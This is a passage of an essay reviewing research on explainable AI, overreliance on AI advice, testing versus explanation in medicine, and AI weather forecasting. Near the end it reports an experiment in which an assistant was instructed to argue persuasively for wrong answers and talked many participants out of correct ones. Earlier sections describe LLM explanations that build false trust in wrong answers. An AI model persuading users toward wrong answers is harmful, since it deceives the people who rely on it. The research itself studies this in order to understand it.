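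If the theory is right, faithfulness matters much less for a single decision than the five-step argument assumes. An argument that an AI invented after choosing its answer would still be useful if a reader could check every step, while a perfectly faithful heatmap may not help a doctor decide whether the patient has a tumour. Fok and Weld accept that a developer checking whether a model relies on shortcuts still needs faithful explanations.

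Even when users can verify an explanation, they may not learn whether the AI's answer is right. If the path crosses a wall, the path is wrong, but the exit may still be the right one, so the user has to solve the maze anyway. And nobody can verify in advance a prediction that a borrower will repay a loan. Two applicants with identical records may receive identical recommendations, yet one repays and the other defaults. If we judge a bank clerk's reliance by the outcome, accepting the recommendation was appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although the clerk had no way to distinguish them. Fok and Weld prefer to judge reliance by whether people follow the AI or their own judgment according to which is more likely to be right. By this standard, users in the opening example who can't tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones should accept them all, which gives them 80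 correct decisions instead of 70.

One experiment suggests that an explanation can help without verifying anything. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023), 26 people thought aloud while predicting incomes and classifying biographies with an AI's help. Attributions increased overreliance. Showing two similar cases, with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each, reduced it, and people then did better than either they or the AI did alone. An AI error on a similar case is a reason for caution but doesn't prove the current answer wrong. The benefit may have come from the true answers, which show the AI's record rather than its reasoning. The sample was small, and Haag's pooled results show no such advantage for examples.

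### Explanations from language models

Language models can produce a fluent argument for almost any answer, including a wrong one. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested how such arguments affect people who can't check the answer themselves. The researchers recruited 125 high-school graduates and gave each eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian entrance exam, along with DeepSeek-R1's answers. They chose the problems so that four of the eight answers were wrong, a much higher error rate than a user of a current model should expect. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

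One group saw only the answers. The others also saw the model's full reasoning, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. The last three columns of the table show the share of correct judgements by how familiar people said they were with the problem.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | "I know the answer" | "I might solve it given time" | "I cannot solve this" |
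|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't quite support their conclusion that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell the difference. Compared with showing the answer alone, showing the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. This widened the gap between the two from 6 points to 21, the same as for two-sided arguments. "False trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was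 highest for people who saw no explanation (47.3%) and lowest for those who saw two-sided arguments (40.9%). Two-sided arguments were also the only explanation that clearly lowered acceptance of wrong answers. But with 25 people in each group, each acceptance rate rests on about 100 judgements, and a difference of seven points could easily be chance.

The results by familiarity are even less certain because the groups are smaller. People who said they knew the answer did best without an explanation and worst with the two-sided arguments, perhaps because a good argument against a right answer made them doubt it. People who were less sure did better with every kind of explanation than without one.

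People were poor judges of whether an explanation helped them. They rated the one-sided argument helpful for 83% of the problems and the full reasoning helpful for 56.5%. They accepted 87% of the answers when they found the full reasoning helpful and 36% when they didn't, but their judgements were correct less often when they found it helpful (56%, compared with 67%).

Sources may be more useful than explanations. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources that people could check reduced reliance on wrong answers. According to Palod and colleagues, inconsistencies in what the model wrote also reduced it. This fits the idea of verifiability, since a source lets the reader check the claim and a contradiction shows that something must be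 wrong.

A quiz tournament supports the same conclusion. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced trivia players competed in teams with AI systems built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one part of the game, the humans agreed on an answer, then saw answers from two AIs, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer. The humans' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, a randomly chosen AI's answers 59.4%, and the final answers 81.7%.

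Teams dropped wrong answers 12% more often when explanations cited specific clues from the question. Gor and colleagues didn't vary the explanations at random, so an AI that cited clues may simply have been right more often. The researchers also watched recordings of the teams' discussions and attributed 54.8% of the decisions to agreement between AIs, 35% to the players' own knowledge and only 4.4% to explanations. Players tended to prefer explanations with quotations and wording close to the question, but coherent reasoning was a better sign that the answer was right.

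Giving people evidence does not ensure that they act on it. Martin-Boyle and colleagues built a tool that splits a language model's answer into separate claims, matches each with evidence from scientific papers, and marks unsupported claims. Twenty-six NASA researchers edited AI-written drafts with this tool and with an ordinary one that linked to passages in the papers. They trusted the language model less with the new tool (3.68 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.22), but they changed no more of the text than with the ordinary one, and they found the new tool harder to use. The study measured only how much they edited, so they may have corrected different things, but it is at least as likely that they had more doubts and no time to pursue them.

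### Making people think first

The most direct remedy for overreliance is to have people answer before they see the AI's advice. Researchers call this cognitive forcing, a term that also covers measures such as making people wait before the explanation appears. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that in an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), cognitive forcing made people accept fewer wrong predictions, but also fewer right ones. In the opening example, lowering acceptance of wrong answers from 60% to 40% adds 2.8 correct decisions. If acceptance of right answers also falls from 80% to 70%, that removes 2.4, leaving a net gain of 0.4.

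Participants in that experiment also performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least, so a company that designs its software by user ratings would probably remove the feature that improved performance.

The quiz teams always answered before seeing the AI answers, and they gave up a right answer for a wrong one only 1.7% of the time. Answering first may not be the reason, because no team saw the AI answers first for comparison. The people who judged car prices also answered first, and they still abandoned right judgements for wrong advice. Committing to an answer also makes people less willing to give it up. When the quiz players were wrong and one AI agreed with them, they failed to adopt the other AI's correct answer 64.5% of the time.

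Other remedies have similar drawbacks. Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite experiments in which marking uncertain words, or withholding the direct answer, reduced overreliance. These measures often slowed people down and did not reliably help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Two-sided arguments give people twice as much to read. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies of people's tendency to follow automated advice against better evidence. They conclude that explanations often fail to improve accuracy, and that getting people to verify the advice is the most promising approach. But heavy workloads and time pressure make people follow bad advice and also leave them little time to verify it.

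People can save effort by checking selectively. Fok and Weld give the example of a user who knows that an AI almost never raises a false alarm. This user can accept every alarm and check only the cases where the AI found nothing. This requires knowing how often the AI makes each kind of mistake, which an explanation of a single answer doesn't show.

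## Trusting a model without an explanation

People can test a model to learn how often it makes mistakes, even without an explanation of how it works. Yet Samek and colleagues called it an absolute necessity in health care to use models that experts can interpret and verify. If testing can show that a model deserves trust, explanations may still be useful in health care, but they aren't required.

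Most of this debate concerns medicine. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 papers that argue for or against requiring explainability. It found no consensus and no trend over time.

### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

The best-known case against requiring explanations comes from the philosopher Alex John London, whose 2019 argument Blackman and Veerapen quote at length. Doctors prescribe lithium to stabilise mood without knowing how it works, because trials have shown that it does. London thinks hospitals should judge models by rigorous testing too. A convincing explanation can also do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because of a theory that removing as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer from returning, and trials eventually showed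 the theory was false. London adds that choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to understand puts patients at risk.

This is a strong argument against replacing tests with explanations, but hardly anyone proposes that. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, call the choice between testing and explanation a "false dichotomy". They argue that hospitals should test every model thoroughly and can then ask separately whether it also needs an explanation. They also doubt the comparison with drugs. A model may have more in common with an x-ray machine, which only trained specialists may operate because somebody has to understand how it can fail.

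Test results also carry over from one hospital to another less well for models than for drugs. A drug is the same molecule everywhere, but a model's accuracy depends on each hospital's cameras, records and staff habits. One of the reviewed papers describes a model that outperformed eye specialists during development but couldn't grade many of the images from a hospital in Thailand, where the lighting was poor.

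The Thai case shows the limits of testing, but an explanation would probably not have helped, because a heatmap of an image from the original clinic contains no information about the lighting in Thailand. People found the problem by using the model there.

### What a test leaves out

Suppose a hospital tests a model on 1,000 patients, 20 of whom are pregnant. If the model is wrong for all 20 pregnant patients and right for 97% of the others, its overall accuracy is still about 95%. Measuring accuracy separately for pregnant patients would reveal the fault, but only if somebody thought to do it.

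Even a perfect score on those 20 patients would be weak evidence. If the model's true error rate for such patients is $p$, the chance that it makes no mistakes in $n$ independent cases is

$$(1-p)^n$$

For $n = 20$, this chance is still 5% when $p$ is about 14%. The hospital therefore can't rule out, at the usual level of confidence, that the model is wrong for one pregnant patient in seven. With 1,000 patients and no mistakes, the limit would be about 0.3%. But the formula applies only to patients like the ones in the test, so it gives no guarantee for patients at another hospital or images from a new scanner.

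The best argument for explanations is that they can reveal faults that tests didn't cover. If an explanation shows that a model relies on the marks one hospital prints on its x-rays, staff can predict that the model will fail at other hospitals before anyone tries it there. Cinà and colleagues also suggest using explanations to discard implausible models before an expensive trial. But in the experiments on unsuspected shortcuts, people often missed the fault even with an explanation, so a hospital can't rely on explanations to find what its tests missed.

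### Predictions for a single patient

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argued that the explanation methods of the time were unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients. Their reason, as Cinà and colleagues summarise it, was that a doctor often can't tell whether the explanation of a single prediction makes sense and has to fall back on intuition. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* reports that a study published in October 2022 also found heatmaps too unreliable to validate individual clinical decisions.

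Ghassemi and colleagues recommend rigorous validation instead, both internal (on new data from the same source) and external (on data from elsewhere). They warn against requiring explainability for clinical use. The pneumonia network trained on x-rays from New York and the NIH supports their recommendation, because the external test in Indiana revealed its weakness without a heatmap.

Cinà and colleagues reply that the objection mostly applies to images, where a single pixel means nothing. If an explanation of a prediction from health records singles out a patient's glucose and body mass index, a doctor can consider whether these should matter. The psychologists at the Danish clinic noticed an overlooked phobia this way. But the German cardiologists misread tables of ordinary blood values, so familiar variables don't guarantee that people understand the explanation.

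### Trust in a reliable process

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that explanations can't provide the grounds for trusting a black box. An explanation method is itself a computation that its users can't follow, so they would first need a reason to trust the method. Durán and Jongsma instead defend computational reliabilism, the view that people are justified in believing an output if the process behind it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Hospital staff could trust a program that calculates chemotherapy doses, for example, on four kinds of evidence:

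- Developers have compared its results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- They have checked that the results don't depend on some artefact of the model.
- The program, or the methods behind it, have a record of success and failure in use.
- Experts in the field have judged it sound.

The objection to explanation methods is weaker than it seems, because researchers can test these methods too, for instance on networks whose correct explanation they know. By Durán and Jongsma's own standard, a method that passes such tests deserves some trust even if its users can't follow the calculation. Durán and Jongsma are also inconsistent about transparency. Their abstract presents reliabilism as an approach that doesn't require it, but they later call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that a black box is reliable.

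A record of reliability also applies only to the place and time in which it was collected. Durán and Jongsma note that Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at hospitals in New York and Copenhagen. *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* adds that a system's trustworthiness can change over time. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* reports a common account of trust, from Ferrario and colleagues, in which trusting a medical algorithm means relying on it while monitoring it less. Such trust saves a hospital work but looks risky, because the hospital may not notice when a new scanner makes the model worse.

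A justified belief in a prediction doesn't determine how someone should act on it. In an example from Durán and Jongsma, a reliable model warns that a premature baby may develop sepsis. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both accept the prediction but disagree about which risk is worse, so an explanation of the model wouldn't resolve this.

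### Is a doctor in charge enough?

Blackman and Veerapen conclude that the arguments so far don't show that explainability is required. Those arguments rule out only black boxes that make clinical decisions on their own. When a doctor decides, the model's output is one piece of information among many, much like a clinical guideline, and about half of all guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion alone. Patients also consent to treatment for conditions whose cause nobody knows.

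But a doctor's supervision is a weaker safeguard than this suggests. Blackman and Veerapen themselves cite evidence that clinicians struggle to tell accurate predictions from inaccurate ones. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians made every diagnosis themselves, and a biased model still misled them.

Blackman and Veerapen also offer a mathematical argument that explainability can never improve performance. If $M$ is the set of all possible models, $R$ the explainable ones among them and $A(m)$ the accuracy of model $m$, then

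$$\max_{m \in R} A(m) \;\le\; \max_{m \in M} A(m)$$

The best of all possible models must do at least as well as the best readable one, but the two may do equally well. On the pneumonia data, the readable model did at least as well as the black boxes. Developers also never find the best possible model. They choose one using limited data, so searching among fewer models can give a better result.

### A proposal to move beyond XAI

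In February 2026, Afroogh and colleagues proposed that researchers stop trying to explain black boxes to users and work on four alternatives:

- **Interactive AI** means that communities of experts certify systems by checking predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. Certification has the same limits as any other test, and experts who check against established knowledge could reject a correct discovery, as they might have rejected AlphaGo's move 37.
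- **AI epistemology** would provide scientific foundations for the field. This could lead to better standards, but it gives a hospital nothing to use in the meantime.
- **User-sensible AI** adapts systems to particular groups of users, with experts as intermediaries. A system that adapts to what its users find sensible may become more plausible without becoming more accurate.
- **Model-centred interpretability** studies a network's inner workings without claiming to explain the world. Researchers would still have to show that their findings are faithful, which is hard for large networks.

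Afroogh and colleagues accept that explanation tools are useful for debugging, so their proposal is less radical than its title suggests. They object to explanations meant to win users' trust, and would prefer people to rely on a system because it performs consistently and its outputs can be verified. Weather forecasters have already adopted AI for roughly these reasons.

### How AI weather forecasts came into use

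Weather forecasting is a good test because Tuia and colleagues made their case for explainability in Earth science. In a later paper, Tuia and colleagues linked ordinary modelling with "what" questions and explainable AI with more ambitious "what if" questions. Huang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that opacity was hindering the adoption of AI models for prediction.

On 25 February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began issuing forecasts from a neural network called AIFS. ECMWF says it was the first international forecasting centre to make a global data-driven model part of its operational service. AIFS runs beside the centre's older model, IFS, which calculates the weather from physical equations. ECMWF trained AIFS on a reconstruction of the weather between 1979 and 2018, and then on its own operational analyses, which are estimates of the atmosphere's state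 at a given moment (*MAUSAM*, 2025).

The published case for AIFS is based on its scores. *AIFS* (2024) compared the two models on many variables. AIFS generally had much smaller errors after the first day, but did worse on the first day when judged against the analyses, and its results for rain were mixed. When AIFS went into operation, ECMWF (2025) reported that it beat physics-based models by up to 20% on many measures, including tropical cyclone tracks. It also used about a thousandth of the energy to make a forecast.

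On a single measure, a forecast that is certain to be wrong can score better than one that may be right. Suppose tomorrow's wind will be either 10 or 30 metres per second, with equal probability. A forecast of 20 always has a squared error of 100, while a forecast of 30 has a squared error of either 0 or 400, which averages 200. It therefore helps to check a model's "forecast activity", roughly how much its forecasts vary. *AIFS* reported that its model's forecast activity was somewhat lower than that of IFS.

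The developers also built physical limits into the model. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) describes "bounding layers" that keep the outputs physically consistent, and can, for example, turn a negative amount of rain into zero. These limits substantially improved the rain forecasts. Because the last layer enforces them, people can know that the outputs will stay within the limits without understanding the rest of the network.

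According to Huang and colleagues, ECMWF planned to use explanations to improve its models and discover new natural phenomena. In feedback published in an ECMWF newsletter, users instead welcomed information about verification and the model's characteristics, which they said helped build trust. They also noted that machine-learning forecasts were more accurate for many variables and less "jumpy", meaning they changed less from one run to the next. On 1 July 2025, ECMWF added a version that produces 51 slightly different forecasts, because users gain much more from seeing the full range of possible weather.

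So a model can enter high-stakes use without explanations of its individual predictions. But forecasters have advantages that most hospitals lack. They learn within days whether a forecast was right, they collect results from the whole world, and they can compare AIFS with a physical model every day. Even so, they can't see how the model handles a storm unlike any in its training data until one arrives. The usual scores also compare forecasts with ECMWF's analyses, which depend partly on a physical model, so independent comparisons with observations, such as the one that *MAUSAM* makes for the South Asian monsoon, are valuable.

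### Answers that people can check directly

Some outputs need no track record at all. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps built from polynomials, such as

$$F(x,y) = (x + y^2,\; y)$$

The rates of change of such a map form a square table, whose determinant measures how the map stretches space near each point. For $F$, the determinant is 1 everywhere, and another polynomial map, $(u,v) \mapsto (u - v^2,\, v)$, reverses $F$. According to the conjecture, a polynomial inverse exists whenever the determinant is a nonzero constant.

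In 2026, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable showed that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. To check such a counterexample, one confirms that the map's Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant and that the map sends two different points to the same place, so it has no inverse. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify, but he still worked to understand it. The calculation proves that the conjecture is false but doesn't explain why this map works or how to find others.

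| Output | How to check it | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexample | Do the calculation | Why it works |
| Proof in a formal language | Run a proof checker | Whether the formal statement means what people intended |
| Delivery route | Follow it on a map | Whether a shorter route exists |
| Computer program | Run tests | What it does with other inputs |
| Weather forecast | Wait a few days | Whether the next forecast will be right |
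| Diagnosis | Do a biopsy or another definitive test, if one exists | Whether the model would be right for other patients |
| Prediction that a borrower will default | Lend the money and wait | What refused applicants would have done |

The checks at the top of the table can happen before anyone acts on the output. A forecaster can verify a forecast only after the event, which helps with later decisions but not with the present one. A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it, so it can't measure how often it wrongly refuses people unless it lends to some applicants the model would reject.

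### Can people learn from feedback?

Users may not adjust their trust in a model even when outcomes show how good it is. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with psychology students. The students answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic, probability and general facts, then discussed five of them with an assistant built on GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model since withdrawn. The researchers instructed the assistant to argue for a particular answer, whether right or wrong.

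The assistant answered all of the first four questions correctly for some participants and incorrectly for others. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often participants then adopted its answer.

| Experiment | Assistant right four times | Assistant wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| 1: correct answer shown after each conversation | 95% | 61% |
| 2: no feedback | 90% | 89% |
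| 3: correct answer shown after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| 3: no feedback | 38% | 48% |

Experiment 3 is the most informative because the researchers assigned feedback at random and ended with the question that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence. Participants who received feedback relied much less on an assistant that had been wrong, but the assistant's record made no significant difference to how much the others relied on it. In Experiment 2, participants without feedback rated the bad assistant as wrong more often than the good one, but followed it just as readily.

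Feedback on a model's past answers can also lead people to trust a wrong one. In Experiment 3, the assistant's last answer was always wrong. Participants had on average been 95% confident in their own correct answer, yet 67% of those who had seen the assistant get four answers right gave theirs up. They had learned how good the assistant had been, but couldn't tell that it was wrong this time. The assistant's arguments made people more likely to adopt the wrong answer. Averaged over all conditions, 42% did so after a conversation, compared with 17% after a one-line hint without reasons.

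These experiments were short and used an assistant instructed to mislead people. A real assistant is seldom wrong every time, and people may need more than four answers to judge one that is wrong now and then. People also rarely get such clear feedback in ordinary life. Jones and colleagues point out that the results of financial or career advice arrive late and depend on many other things.

### When something else can replace an explanation

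Testing can replace explanation when new cases resemble the tested ones, the tests include enough of the cases where mistakes would do the most harm, and somebody keeps comparing predictions with outcomes. Daily weather forecasts nearly meet these conditions. A diagnostic model can meet them too if the hospital tests it on its own patients and stops using it when its accuracy falls.

Users can learn how far to trust a model in general if feedback arrives soon and clearly shows whether the model was right. To catch a particular mistake before acting, though, they need an output they can check directly, and the check has to cover what matters for the task. A delivery company may not need to check whether a shorter route exists, but someone running an untested program on a bank's accounts should check what it does with unusual inputs.

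None of these substitutes works well for a model that predicts whether a patient will develop a rare complication ten years from now. The hospital has few past cases, no quick feedback and no way to check the answer today. An explanation might reveal an implausible reason for the prediction, and a readable model would make such reasons easier to find. But neither can show that the prediction is right, so the hospital should rely less on the prediction, even if the explanation looks good. Good test results also can't replace an explanation for someone with a legal right to one, because they don't show why a company refused that person.
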